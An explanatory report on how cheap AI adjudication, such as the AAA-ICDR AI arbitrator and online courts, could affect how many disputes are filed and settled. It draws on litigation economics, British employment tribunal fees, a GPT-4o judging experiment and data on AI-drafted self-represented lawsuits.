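# How Cheap Automated Adjudication Could Change Dispute Volume and Settlement

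## How do disputes end today, and what would an automated adjudicator change?

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide who wins a legal or commercial dispute. The software may issue a binding decision itself or draft one for a person to check, change and sign. Online dispute resolution (ODR) is a broader term for handling a dispute over the internet at any stage from negotiation to decision, and a human judge often makes the decision.

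Automated adjudication matters economically mainly because of its price. Judges have limited time, and fees, queues and lawyers' bills restrict who gets it. If software made decisions cheap, people might bring claims that they now don't pursue. The effect on settlement is harder to predict, because parties would save less by settling if decisions were cheap, but they would also have less to argue about if they could foresee the outcome. There is almost no data yet on disputes decided by software, so most of the evidence comes from related changes, such as new court fees, online tribunals and AI-drafted claims.

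In courts, tribunals and arbitration, the claimant brings a claim against the respondent. Arbitration is a private substitute for court. The parties agree, often in a contract signed long before the dispute, that an arbitrator will decide it, and courts enforce the arbitrator's ruling, called an award.

### What becomes of 100 grievances

Few disputes reach court. The best-known figures are old and come from Richard Miller and Austin Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981), which used a survey of about 5,000 American households on recent problems worth $1,000 or more (roughly $4,000 in today's money). Of every 100 grievances, 28 ended without the person asking the other side for anything. The other 72 became claims. The other side agreed to 27 of those without dispute and refused all or part of the remaining 45. People took about 10 of the original 100 grievances to a lawyer and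 about 5 to court.

The average covers wide differences between types of grievance. Of 100 people who believed they had suffered illegal discrimination, only 29 complained to the party responsible, and fewer than one went to court. Of 100 with a grievance after a divorce, 45 went to court. A forum that made claiming cheaper could therefore draw on many unvoiced grievances in some fields and very few in others.

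Filing a case often doesn't lead to a decision on its merits. For *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (2015), the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves American courts, studied about 925,000 civil cases from ten urban counties. It found that 46% ended in a judgment, but the researchers thought most of these were default decisions, in which the claimant wins because the respondent never answered. Courts dismissed about a third of the cases, some after unrecorded settlements. They listed another 10% as settled and held trials in only 4%.

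Combining the two sources gives about one trial for every 500 grievances. This figure is rough because Miller and Sarat counted households' grievances, while much of the state courts' work is companies suing households over debts, and the two sets of data are three decades apart. But the error would have to be enormous to change the conclusion that disputes rarely end in a decision after both sides have argued their case.

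The money and effort a dispute takes explain much of this. People drop a grievance when starting a claim would take more than they expect to get from it. Some respondents default because answering would take more than their defence seems worth, while others never learn of the claim or have no defence.

Suppose a builder claims $10,000 from a client, both think the builder has a 60% chance of winning, and a decision would cost each of them $2,000 that neither can recover. The builder expects $6,000 from a decision, less $2,000 in costs, or $4,000. The client expects to lose $6,000 and spend $2,000, or $8,000 in all. Any payment between $4,000 and $8,000 leaves both better off than a decision would. The width of this settlement range, $4,000, equals the decision costs, C, which are everything the two parties together would spend if the dispute went to a decision. Parties who go before a judge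 usually disagree about the odds by enough to eliminate the range, or bargain badly, or want a ruling for its own sake.

### Drafting, predicting and deciding

News about "AI in the courts" covers three uses of the technology that have different effects on this arithmetic.

Drafting software helps a party write a claim, a defence or a brief. It lowers the cost of filing and preparing a case, but it does not help the judge, who now has more to read. AI-drafted lawsuits are already increasing in American courts, and human judges still decide them.

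Predictive software estimates what a decision would be. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026), the world's largest private provider of dispute resolution, launched such a tool, the Resolution Simulator. One party to a construction dispute uploads its documents and receives a non-binding simulated decision, which it can use to plan its case or choose a bargaining position. Because the simulation uses only that party's documents, its accuracy is limited by how well the party knows what its opponent will file. The opponent doesn't see the result unless the user shares it.

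Deciding software produces a ruling or a draft of one. Only this kind of software changes the price of a decision. Software that checks a creditor's request for a default judgment is a borderline case, because no one has appeared to argue the other side.

The same firm can sell all of these products, and they are easy to confuse. In its June 2026 explainer, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association carefully distinguishes the Simulator from its deciding tool, which works from both parties' submissions and issues a binding award. But the two use the same reasoning and analysis, so a litigant could, in principle, run the program beforehand, whereas a litigant before a human judge can only guess at the judge's habits.

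### Fee, own costs, delay and predictability

An automated adjudicator can change four things, and it need not change them together.

The forum's fee is what the court or arbitration provider charges. Software that does most of an arbitrator's reading and writing should lower that fee, though a provider with few competitors may keep the savings.

The parties' own costs, which are what they spend on lawyers, evidence and their own time, are often the larger part of C. If the forum charges $2,000 and each side spends $4,000 preparing, C is $10,000. Abolishing the fee reduces C to $8,000, while keeping the fee and halving each side's preparation costs reduces it to $6,000. A decision can therefore be expensive to obtain even when the forum charges nothing. The American Arbitration Association attributes part of the expense of disputes to the hours that parties spend organising records, framing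 issues and exchanging submissions, and a cheaper arbitrator does not by itself reduce those hours.

Delay is the time from filing to decision. Shortening it benefits a claimant who needs to be paid, but hurts a respondent who wants to keep the money longer and may be counting on the claimant to lose patience.

Predictability is how closely the parties can foresee the decision. Both sides may be able to foresee it, or only one, such as the user of a one-party simulator. Of the four, predictability is the least certain to improve, because software can be consistent yet opaque, and a party who has never seen it decide a case may find it harder to predict than a local judge.

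### The AAA-ICDR AI arbitrator

The most prominent working example is the AI arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (AAA-ICDR). It opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing, according to the Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The developers trained it on the Association's past construction awards (more than 1,500, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, 2026), then refined it with expert-labelled examples.

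The choice of field was deliberate. Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, two arbitration lawyers writing in Law360 (2025), pointed out that these construction disputes are typically small, fairly standard and governed by familiar contract forms. They added that arbitrating small construction claims often costs too much for the amount at stake. People now drop such claims, so the field is a good place to look for new ones if the price really falls.

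A case runs as follows, on the account in American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the product's own page:

1. After the initial filing steps, each party submits a position statement with its arguments, evidence and legal authority.
2. The software summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law. The parties confirm that the summaries are right, or edit them.
3. The software writes a summary of the whole case, with the parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties comment, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.
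4. The software summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who reviews and edits the result.
5. The software analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
6. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, signs it and issues it.

The parties see only the final award, not the analysis of the issues or the draft award. Neither they nor anyone else trying to judge whether the human review is a real check can tell how much the arbitrator changed the draft. The software takes over much of the arbitrator's reading and writing, but the parties still assemble their own cases and must now also check the software's summaries.

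The only figures for the savings are the American Arbitration Association's own, and they look like projections. A fact sheet prepared in October 2025, before the service opened, already gave cost savings of 35% or more and time savings of 20–25% (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Bates and Torres-Fowler described the same numbers in December as expected savings. The Association now advertises cost savings of 35–45% and attributes its numbers to "early results". Yet Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's briefing published in May, reported that the tool had issued no awards as of March, so the early figures were not based on a run of completed cases. The Association's product page does not give the number of disputes decided.

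The time figures also don't quite agree. Akin Gump reported a projection of 30 to 45 days to an award, compared with 60 to 75 days for a typical small documents-only case. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised one. The Association gives a single percentage for cost savings, without separating savings on its own fee from savings on the parties' legal bills. That breakdown would be the most useful detail for predicting effects on filing and settlement. The savings are measured against ordinary documents-only arbitration, which is already cheap, and would be larger compared with a case that has a hearing.

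The service has started slowly partly because both parties must agree to use it, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. If one declines, the case goes to a human arbitrator. Once a dispute has begun, a respondent who gains from delay, or who hopes the expense will make the claimant give up, has good reason to decline. The tool can have little effect on how many people file until contracts name it in advance. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect drafters to start experimenting with such clauses. In 2026 the Association extended the service beyond construction to commercial disputes, though it still handles only two-party cases without a hearing.

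### How far a human signature holds up the price

A human arbitrator is involved partly for legal reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes Amy Schmitz, a law professor who called it questionable whether courts would enforce an award under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 if no human had signed off on it. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI and sent it to the State Assembly. David Horton, another law professor, told Bloomberg that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

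A signature may not be enough either. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reported that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, in what seems to be the first decision of its kind. Akin Gump raised a related worry about awards that must be enforced in another country. The New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitral awards, requires that "arbitrators" make the award, and a losing party could argue that they did not.

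These doubts affect cost because, if the law requires a person to have really considered the case, each decision takes some hours of professional time, and the price cannot fall below the cost of those hours. The Association's projected saving of around a third is about what one would expect from a process that still uses a human arbitrator.

Services without that constraint promise much more. Arbitrus.ai, which sells arbitration by software, advertises a price of $10,000, against $100,000 for conventional arbitration. The comparison depends heavily on which conventional arbitration the company has in mind, since many small disputes cost far less than $100,000 to arbitrate. An award from such a service also has to survive the objection that Schmitz describes, so a claimant should discount the value of a cheap award by the chance that a court will refuse to enforce it.

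### The same appeal before judges and before a model

An experiment can examine whether software would decide more predictably than people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

The case came from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding atrocities by supplying the forces that committed them. On appeal he argued that the prosecution had to show that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn told some judges that the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, and told others that he publicly ridiculed the tribunal. They also varied the earlier ruling that judges received. Some got a ruling that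 specific direction was unnecessary, which supported affirming the conviction, and others got one that required it, which supported reversal. Legally, the earlier ruling should have had some influence even though it did not bind the judges, and the defendant's character should have had none.

Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and ran each of the four versions 25 times with different random seeds. Two of the documents were too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

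The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. The precedent did have a statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The gap between the judges and the model was widest where law and sympathy conflicted. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model affirmed in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. Law students who had taken the same test behaved much like the model, with 91% affirming.

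Judges given identical papers split 40 to 60, so the outcome depended largely on who was judging, which makes it hard for a party to predict. Using a single model removes that source of uncertainty. GPT-4o's stated reasons also never contradicted its decisions, while in about a tenth of the human decisions the judge's reasons pointed to the opposite result, though the judges were working under a one-hour limit.

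Three of the paper's findings make the model look less dependable than 25 out of 25 suggests.

The precedent for reversal lowered the model's rate of affirming convictions from 98% to about 76%, so a party with the better legal authority would usually still have lost. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards affirming.

The wording of the prompt also affected the model's decisions. When the researchers told the model that real judges feel sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, its decisions showed no effect of sympathy, but the effect of precedent disappeared. Anyone trying to predict such an adjudicator's decisions would need to know its instructions and that the operator had not changed them since.

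The model was also poor at predicting human judges. Asked how many of 25 federal judges would affirm, it answered 18 (72%) in three of the four versions and 17 in the other. Where the precedent supported conviction, the real judges had affirmed about 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one, so a forecast of 72% was far from both. A program's own rulings may therefore be easy to predict even if it is poor at predicting a human judge's.

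The experiment covers one case, with agreed facts and a single question of law, whereas small disputes more often depend on who is telling the truth about something like a leaking roof. Posner and Saran also warn that 25 runs of one model are not comparable to 25 judges, because the runs differ only by chance. Human judges make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many cases, but a program that misreads a standard contract clause will misread it for everyone, and the parties who gain from the error will learn to file. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but tests on numerous other models largely confirmed the pattern, so the tendency to follow precedent does not seem to be specific to one model. On balance, the study is decent evidence that software would decide similar cases more consistently than judges do, but much weaker evidence that litigants could predict those decisions.

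### Whether people would accept the result

Cheap decisions change little if the parties refuse to submit to them, or if losers fight every award. Quinn Emanuel quotes the American Arbitration Association as saying that no one would trust an arbitrator that returned an answer two seconds after somebody pressed a button. The Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi, which found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who do not. Experience may increase trust, but people who already trust a tool are also more likely to use it, and the Association has a product to sell. The respondents were also professionals, not the people whose money is at stake.

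In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that ordinary people judged proceedings before an AI judge to be less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap narrowed when the litigant got a hearing before the AI judge, and when the decision was easier to interpret. It seemed to come mostly from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness, and less from a feeling that a machine cannot understand a person. Those doubts could fade if the systems proved accurate.

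Those participants were rating other people's cases. Someone who has just lost $8,000 because of a program's decision may be less forgiving, while someone who could never have afforded a hearing before a human may be more forgiving. The remedies also cost money. A hearing takes up the parties' time, and a documents-only procedure is cheap partly because it has no hearing.

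## When does a cheaper decision lead more people to file?

In the simplest economic model of litigation, people file a claim when their chance of winning, multiplied by the award they would get, exceeds the forum's fee plus their own costs. The economist Steven Shavell set out this rule in *Suit, Settlement, and Trial* (1982).

In the working-paper version, *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial* (1981), Shavell gives the example of a claimant who would spend $1,000 on a trial to win $10,000. Suing makes sense if the chance of winning is above 10%, because the expected award is then more than the trial costs. A 75% chance gives an expected award of $7,500, while a 5% chance gives only $500.

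By the same rule, a claim is worth filing only if it exceeds the cost divided by the chance of winning. With a 50% chance of winning and a cost of $1,000, only claims above $2,000 are worth filing. If the cost falls to $100, the threshold falls to $200.

The number of extra claims then depends on how many people have a grievance worth between $200 and $2,000. Suppose 1,000 people have grievances, with values spread evenly from zero to $10,000. If bringing a claim costs $1,000, 800 of them file, and if it costs $100, 980 file. The 90% cut in cost raises filings by less than a quarter because most of these people would have filed at the higher cost.

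Small grievances may instead be far more common than large ones. Suppose the number of people with a grievance above a given value is inversely proportional to that value. Ten times as many people then have a grievance above $200 as above $2,000, so the same cut in cost raises filings tenfold. The table starts both cases at 800 filings and adds a smaller cut of 35%, the low end of the savings that the American Arbitration Association advertises for its AI arbitrator.

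| Claimant's cost | Smallest claim worth filing | Filings if values are spread evenly | Filings if small grievances dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $2,000 | 800 | 800 |
| $650 | $1,300 | 870 | about 1,230 |
| $100 | $200 | 980 | 8,000 |

It is hard to know which column is closer to the truth because nobody counts the grievances that people never voice. Miller and Sarat's household survey doesn't help much because it left out small problems, where a very cheap forum would make the most difference. Unreturned deposits and faulty purchases are presumably much more common than five-figure losses, so the right-hand column seems the better guess, at least for consumers.

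The price itself matters as well as the percentage saved. Arbitrus.ai advertises a 90% saving, but a claimant who had to pay its full $10,000 price and had an even chance of winning would still expect to lose money on any claim below $20,000.

### Costs, risk, delay and settlement

Shavell's basic example assumes that each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States. Under the British rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Suppose the claimant would spend $1,000 and the respondent $1,500, so that a losing claimant would owe $2,500. A claimant with a 75% chance of winning then expects to pay $625, less than the $1,000 due under the American rule. A claimant with a 5% chance expects to pay $2,375. The expected cost is the same under both rules at a 60% chance of winning, so the British rule encourages claimants who think their chances are better than that and discourages those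 who think they are worse.

Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*, studied a British patent court that capped the costs a winner could recover, a compromise between making the loser pay and having each side pay its own costs. In their model, the cap could raise or lower the number of claims. That makes sense if a cap reassures people who fear losing but reduces what those who expect to win can recover.

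Loser-pays rules would also weaken the effect of a cheaper decision if only the claimant's costs fell. In Shavell's $10,000 example, a claimant under the British rule needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. If software cut the claimant's costs from $1,000 to $100 while the respondent still spent $1,500, the break-even chance would fall only to about 14%. Under the American rule, the same saving would cut the break-even chance from 10% to 1%. A respondent with an expensive lawyer can therefore still deter claims in a cheap forum, unless the forum limits the legal costs a winner can recover.

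People who dislike risk need a better chance of winning before they will sue. Shavell calculates this for a claimant with $5,000 in total wealth, using a standard formula in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Under the American rule, this person needs about a 13.5% chance of winning, compared with 10% for someone indifferent to risk. Under the British rule, the figures are about 29% and 20%, because losing would take half of the claimant's wealth. Cutting the cost of a decision helps cautious people by reducing both the average cost of claiming and the amount they lose if the claim fails.

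Delay discourages filing, much as a higher fee does. A claimant who has an even chance of winning and must pay $1,000 up front needs a claim of at least $2,000 to make filing worthwhile if the decision is immediate. If the decision takes a year, and the claimant would accept 80 cents today in place of a dollar then, the minimum rises to $2,500. A forum that decided in a month would remove most of that increase without changing its fee.

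Most people who file don't expect to reach a decision, so whether they file also depends on the settlement they expect. Shavell's *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare* (2026) adds a second condition to the filing rule, which is that the expected settlement must exceed the claimant's costs before trial. For example, a tenant might be able to settle a deposit dispute for $200 but have to spend $250 on preparation before the landlord takes the claim seriously. That tenant has no reason to file, even if the decision is free. Cheap filing can also attract people who want a settlement and would never take the claim to a decision.

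### Employment tribunal fees in Britain

The largest test of the filing rule was a price increase rather than a cut. Until July 2013, workers in Great Britain could bring a claim to an employment tribunal for free. The government then introduced fees, which the Supreme Court struck down four years later. The same tribunals kept deciding the same kinds of claims, so this is unusually clean evidence on the effect of price, separate from speed or predictability.

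The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) lists the fees. A worker with a simple "type A" claim, such as one for unpaid wages, paid £160 to file and £230 before the hearing, or £390 in total. A more complex "type B" claim, such as one for unfair dismissal or discrimination, cost £250 to file and £950 before the hearing, or £1,200 in total. People with low incomes and little savings could apply for a reduction.

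The Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017) reports that claims by individuals fell by about two-thirds after fees were introduced, from about 54,000 in the year to June 2013 to 18,000 in the year to September 2014 and 17,000 the year after. The Ministry estimated that an improving economy would have reduced claims by only about 8% without the fees. Officials had assumed that each £100 of fee would reduce claims by 1% to 5%. Even the higher figure implied a fall of only about 20% for a £390 fee and 60% for a £1,200 fee.

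Fees began everywhere in Great Britain at once, so there is no comparison group. From spring 2014, workers also had to contact Acas, the state conciliation service, before filing, and some settled there. But the fall in claims was so large, and followed the fees so closely, that the fees were very likely the main cause.

The pattern of the fall fits the filing rule well. Over two years, type A complaints fell by 72% and type B complaints by 64%, although the type A fee was a third as large. Type A claims are usually worth less. The median award for unpaid wages, a type A claim, was £900 in 2013, and the £390 fee was 43% of that. The median award for race discrimination, a type B claim, was £4,831 in 2012/13, and the £1,200 fee was 25% of that.

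Tribunals normally ordered a losing employer to refund the worker's £390 fee, but employers often didn't pay. The UK Supreme Court cited government research that found only 49% of successful claimants had received full payment, even after taking enforcement action, and 35% had received nothing. If payment were certain, a worker owed £900 would risk £390 to get back £1,290, which is worthwhile with any chance of winning above 30%. If winning brings only an even chance of being paid, the worker needs a 60% chance of winning, or 88% for a claim worth £500. These sums leave out part-payments and the worker's own time. Software that decided the same claim more cheaply would not make the employer pay.

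Small awards became much rarer after 2013. In 2012/13, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. By 2015/16 only 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760. People with smaller claims had mostly stopped bringing them, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that tribunals had become more generous.

Ministers hoped that fees would discourage weak claims. The Ministry of Justice found that the share of complaints that succeeded fell from 16% in June 2013 to 12% in January 2014, then recovered slightly to 13%. The share that failed rose from about 20% in October 2012 to over 30% in October 2014, although the rise began before the fees. In another official series, reported by the Law Gazette, the success rate fell from 11% in 2012/13 to 6% in late 2015, but the later figure counts only wins at a hearing. The government accepted in court that it had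 no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead.

A fee deters claims with a low expected value, and a strong claim for £400 has a much lower expected value than a weak one for £40,000. The fees probably also changed which claims settled. Some observers told the Ministry that employers were refusing to negotiate until they saw whether the worker would pay the fee.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously held the fees unlawful in July 2017, on reasoning close to the economic rule. According to the Court's summary, people must be able to reasonably afford a fee in practice without giving up an acceptable standard of living. Even an affordable fee prevents access to justice if it makes a claim "futile or irrational", for example when no sensible person would pay it to pursue a modest sum unless they were virtually certain of winning and being paid. The judges contrasted the tribunal's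 flat fees with County Court small-claims fees, which began at £50 for claims up to £300 and rose with the amount at stake. They also noted that the Ministry had not considered whether lower fees might attract enough extra claims to raise more money. The operator of an automated forum would also have to choose between a flat fee and one that rises with the amount claimed.

Abolishing the fees did not bring all the claims back. The tribunals received 50,000 claims from individuals in 2025/26, 39% more than the year before, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). That puts the 2024/25 total at about 36,000, still a third below the level before fees, seven years after the judgment. The comparison with the pre-fee level is rough because of compulsory conciliation, changes in the job market and a new database. The jump in 2025/26 came too late for the end of the fees to explain it.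 Still, the slow recovery suggests that a price cut may not undo the effect of an earlier price rise. Workers and their advisers may have got used to not claiming, and by March 2026 there were 64,000 open individual claims ahead of any new one.

The British tribunal figures may also be a poor guide to automated adjudication because people may react more strongly to a charge for something that used to be free than to a discount on something that was already expensive. The figures show that claim volumes can be very sensitive to price when the sums at stake are small, but not that cutting a $1,000 cost to $100 would triple the number of claims.

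### Larger claims in Ontario, online courts in China

In January 2010, Ontario raised the limit for claims in its Small Claims Court from $10,000 to $25,000 (Canadian). Before then, people with claims between those amounts had to use the slower and more expensive Superior Court or give up part of their claim to fit under the limit. Niblett and Yoon (2017), in *Unintended Consequences*, examined nearly 625,000 claims from the four years before the change and the four years after, and found no significant increase in the number filed.

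That is at most weak evidence against the filing rule, because the change affected only fairly large claims, and there may not have been many of those. If the number of grievances falls in proportion to value, as in the right-hand column of the table, there are only 15% as many grievances worth $10,000 to $25,000 as worth $2,000 to $10,000. Some people with these larger grievances were already suing in the Superior Court or trimming their claims to $10,000, so there would have been even fewer new claims. Niblett and Yoon also compared one period with another, so an unrelated fall in claims after 2010 could have hidden a modest rise.

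The mix of claimants did change after the limit rose. Claimants came on average from richer neighbourhoods, and the share from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods fell the most. Niblett and Yoon consider several explanations, including longer queues and more use of lawyers. If longer queues were responsible, opening the cheaper court to people with larger claims made it less accessible to people with smaller ones.

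China's internet courts come closer to automated adjudication because they reduced the parties' own expense and effort rather than a fee. Hangzhou opened one in 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in 2018. They handle internet-related disputes, such as those over online purchases and copyright, and people can file, submit evidence and attend hearings from home. *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation* (Li, 2025), a draft conference paper, compared the three cities with others that had no such court, before and after the openings. It estimated that the new courts added roughly 1,700 cases per city every six months. Other methods of comparison gave about 1,100 to 1,500.

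The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but there are only three treated cities, all centres of the technology industry. Li also counted published judgments, not filings, so some of the increase could come from the new courts publishing a larger share of their judgments, or from disputes that would once have settled. In Li's model, a small fall in costs produces more court decisions only from disputes that would otherwise have settled. It also leads some people who would have done nothing to make a claim and then settle, but costs must fall further before any of them end up with a decision.

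The increase was also larger for cases with lawyers (about 1,080 per half-year) than for cases without them (about 580). Li attributes the difference to lawyers learning the system once and then using it repeatedly. People who had never thought of suing do not seem to have benefited most.

### Why people do nothing even when filing is cheap

The filing rule assumes that people know they have a claim, can estimate their chances and only have to decide whether filing is worth the cost. Many people never reach that decision. Even in Britain, where tribunal fees clearly reduced claims, most people who gave up didn't mention the fees.

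Acas interviewed more than 2,500 claimants, employers and representatives who had been through its conciliation service in late 2014. The Ministry of Justice reports that 19% of the claimants had neither resolved their dispute nor gone on to a tribunal, and that only a quarter of that group said fees had been a factor. In a separate survey about pregnancy and maternity discrimination, only 5% of the women who had considered a tribunal claim and decided against it said they couldn't afford the fee.

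Those answers are hard to reconcile with a two-thirds fall in claims, and the surveys probably understate the effect of fees. Acas could interview only people who had contacted it, so anyone put off at the outset was missing. Its administrative records showed that about 15% of people settled and 22% filed, compared with 31% and 34% in the survey, so well over half did neither, far more than the survey suggested. Someone who told an interviewer that a claim "wasn't worth the trouble" may well have been thinking of the £390. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that fees were still the reason people gave most often. People's behaviour when the fee changed is better evidence of its effect than the reasons they gave afterwards, but the surveys do suggest that removing a fee leaves many other obstacles in place.

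In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel describes some of these obstacles using a well-known account of how disputes begin. People must first recognise that something has harmed them (naming), then hold someone responsible (blaming), and then ask for a remedy (claiming). Arbel gives the example of a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid her $300. In the story she had been "stiffed", and nobody spoke of a breach of contract. Someone who thinks of the loss as bad luck or bad manners won't look up a tribunal's fee, so lowering the fee won't affect them.

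The housekeeper's missing $300 would also buy only about an hour of a lawyer's time. Arbel cites an average American rate of $292 an hour, and estimates that common disputes cost between $2,754 and $6,370. With an even chance of winning, a person who needed $2,754 of legal help would have no reason to bring a claim below about $5,500, even if the decision were free. If a claimant's total cost is $1,000, including a $100 fee, abolishing the fee lowers the threshold only from $2,000 to $1,800 at the same odds.

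A cheaper decision should therefore have its largest effect on claims that people recognise easily and can bring without a lawyer, such as an unpaid invoice or a withheld deposit. People with other grievances also need help to recognise that they have a claim and to present it. Arbel expects AI tools to give the public this help and argues that estimates of unmet legal need are too low because they leave out people who never identified the problem.

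One estimate that Arbel cites puts the number of legal problems left unresolved in the United States at about 120 million a year, roughly four for every ten people, though he warns that such figures are notoriously unreliable. Not all of these problems are claims waiting for a cheap forum. Some have no respondent who could pay, and companies might avoid causing others if they expected people to claim. Many people with a legal problem are respondents, such as a tenant facing eviction or a borrower sued over a debt. They have nothing to file, and a cheaper decision may make it easier for someone else to file against them.

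## What has AI drafting done to caseloads while judges stayed human?

Recent American lawsuits give some evidence of what happens when only one part of the cost of a dispute falls. AI drafting has made claims cheaper to prepare, but courts still charge fees and human judges still decide the cases.

### More people suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed in US federal courts since fiscal year 2005 (federal fiscal years end in September). They left out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one product. These courts are a demanding test of whether AI drafting increases filings, because filing costs $405, about twice the median fee in state courts, and the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, must set out enough facts to make the claim plausible.

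For almost two decades, about 11% of the cases involved a self-represented litigant, but the share reached 16.8% in 2025. Shah and Levy also ran a sample of complaints through a program that detects AI-written text, and the last column of the table gives the results.

| Year | Self-represented share of cases | Self-represented cases | Sampled complaints flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 | about 11% | 23,210 a year | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
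| 2023 | 11.4% | 27,370 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 31,478 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 41,490 | 10.5% |

The case figures are for fiscal years, while the flagged shares are for calendar years and include complaints that lawyers wrote. The flagged share was 18% in early 2026.

Almost all the growth came from claimants. Cases with a self-represented claimant averaged 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented respondent fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI drafting, so a change at one or two courthouses cannot explain the increase.

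The effect on the courts' total workload was smaller than these figures might suggest, because self-represented cases started from a low base. Federal courts received about 31,170 more civil cases in 2025 than in an average year before 2023, an increase of 14.4%. Of these, 18,280 were self-represented. If AI caused that whole increase, it raised the civil caseload by about 8%. The other 12,890 additional cases had lawyers on both sides. Shah and Levy describe the number of represented cases as essentially constant, but their totals imply a rise of about 7%.

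### New claimants and people who drop their lawyers

A rise in self-representation may come from new lawsuits or from people suing without the lawyer they would once have hired. Shah and Levy include both possibilities in a simple model, in which a person with a grievance can do nothing, hire a lawyer or do the legal work alone. Hiring a lawyer brings a better expected result but costs money. Working alone takes time and effort, and AI reduces both.

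Suppose a claim would bring in $6,000 on average with a lawyer who charges $5,000, and $3,000 without one. The claimant considers the effort of working alone as bad as losing $2,500. Hiring the lawyer leaves $1,000 and working alone leaves $500, so the claimant hires the lawyer. If AI makes that effort only as bad as losing $1,000, working alone leaves $2,000, so the claimant no longer hires the lawyer, but the court still has one case.

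Someone else has a smaller claim, worth $4,000 on average with the same lawyer and $2,000 without. Before AI, this person would lose $1,000 by hiring the lawyer and $500 by working alone, so they don't file. With AI, they would gain $1,000 by working alone, so they file a case that would otherwise never have reached court. AI may also alert people to claims they didn't know they had.

Most of the growth in self-represented filings appears to have come from new claims. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compares about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Self-represented filings rose from an average of 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while represented filings fell from 31,654 to 30,637. Even if the entire drop of roughly 1,000 represented filings came from people who filed without a lawyer instead, it would account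 for less than half of the 2,271 extra self-represented filings.

The true share of people dropping lawyers could be higher if new represented cases replaced those that lawyers lost to self-representation. But in civil rights cases, filings rose both with and without lawyers. In the "other statutory" category, which covers claims under various federal laws, represented filings had started falling before ChatGPT existed.

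### Which kinds of case grew

If AI mainly helps with writing, it should matter most in cases where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. To test this, Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before AI. The types with high rates, which they called "simple", included civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. The "complex" types included patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group but barely moved in the complex one.

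The "simple" and "complex" labels describe litigants' past choices more than legal difficulty, but they also correspond to a difference in paperwork. About 63% of the simple cases, and none of the complex ones, were of types for which the federal courts publish a fill-in complaint form.

Cohen-Sasson found a similar pattern with the courts' standard categories. The share of cases with a self-represented claimant rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights and from 11% to 20% in other statutory cases. It hardly changed in intellectual property, and it fell in social security and immigration.

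The contrast between simple and complex cases is weaker when measured by the number of cases. Shah and Levy report the total activity in each court's self-represented cases and the activity per case, and dividing the total by the per-case figure gives a rough count of cases. By that calculation, an average court received about 49 simple self-represented cases a quarter before AI and 92 in the second quarter of 2025. Complex ones rose from about 12 to 22. Both groups nearly doubled, although simple cases made up more than four-fifths of the increase. AI may be helping people bring complex claims too.

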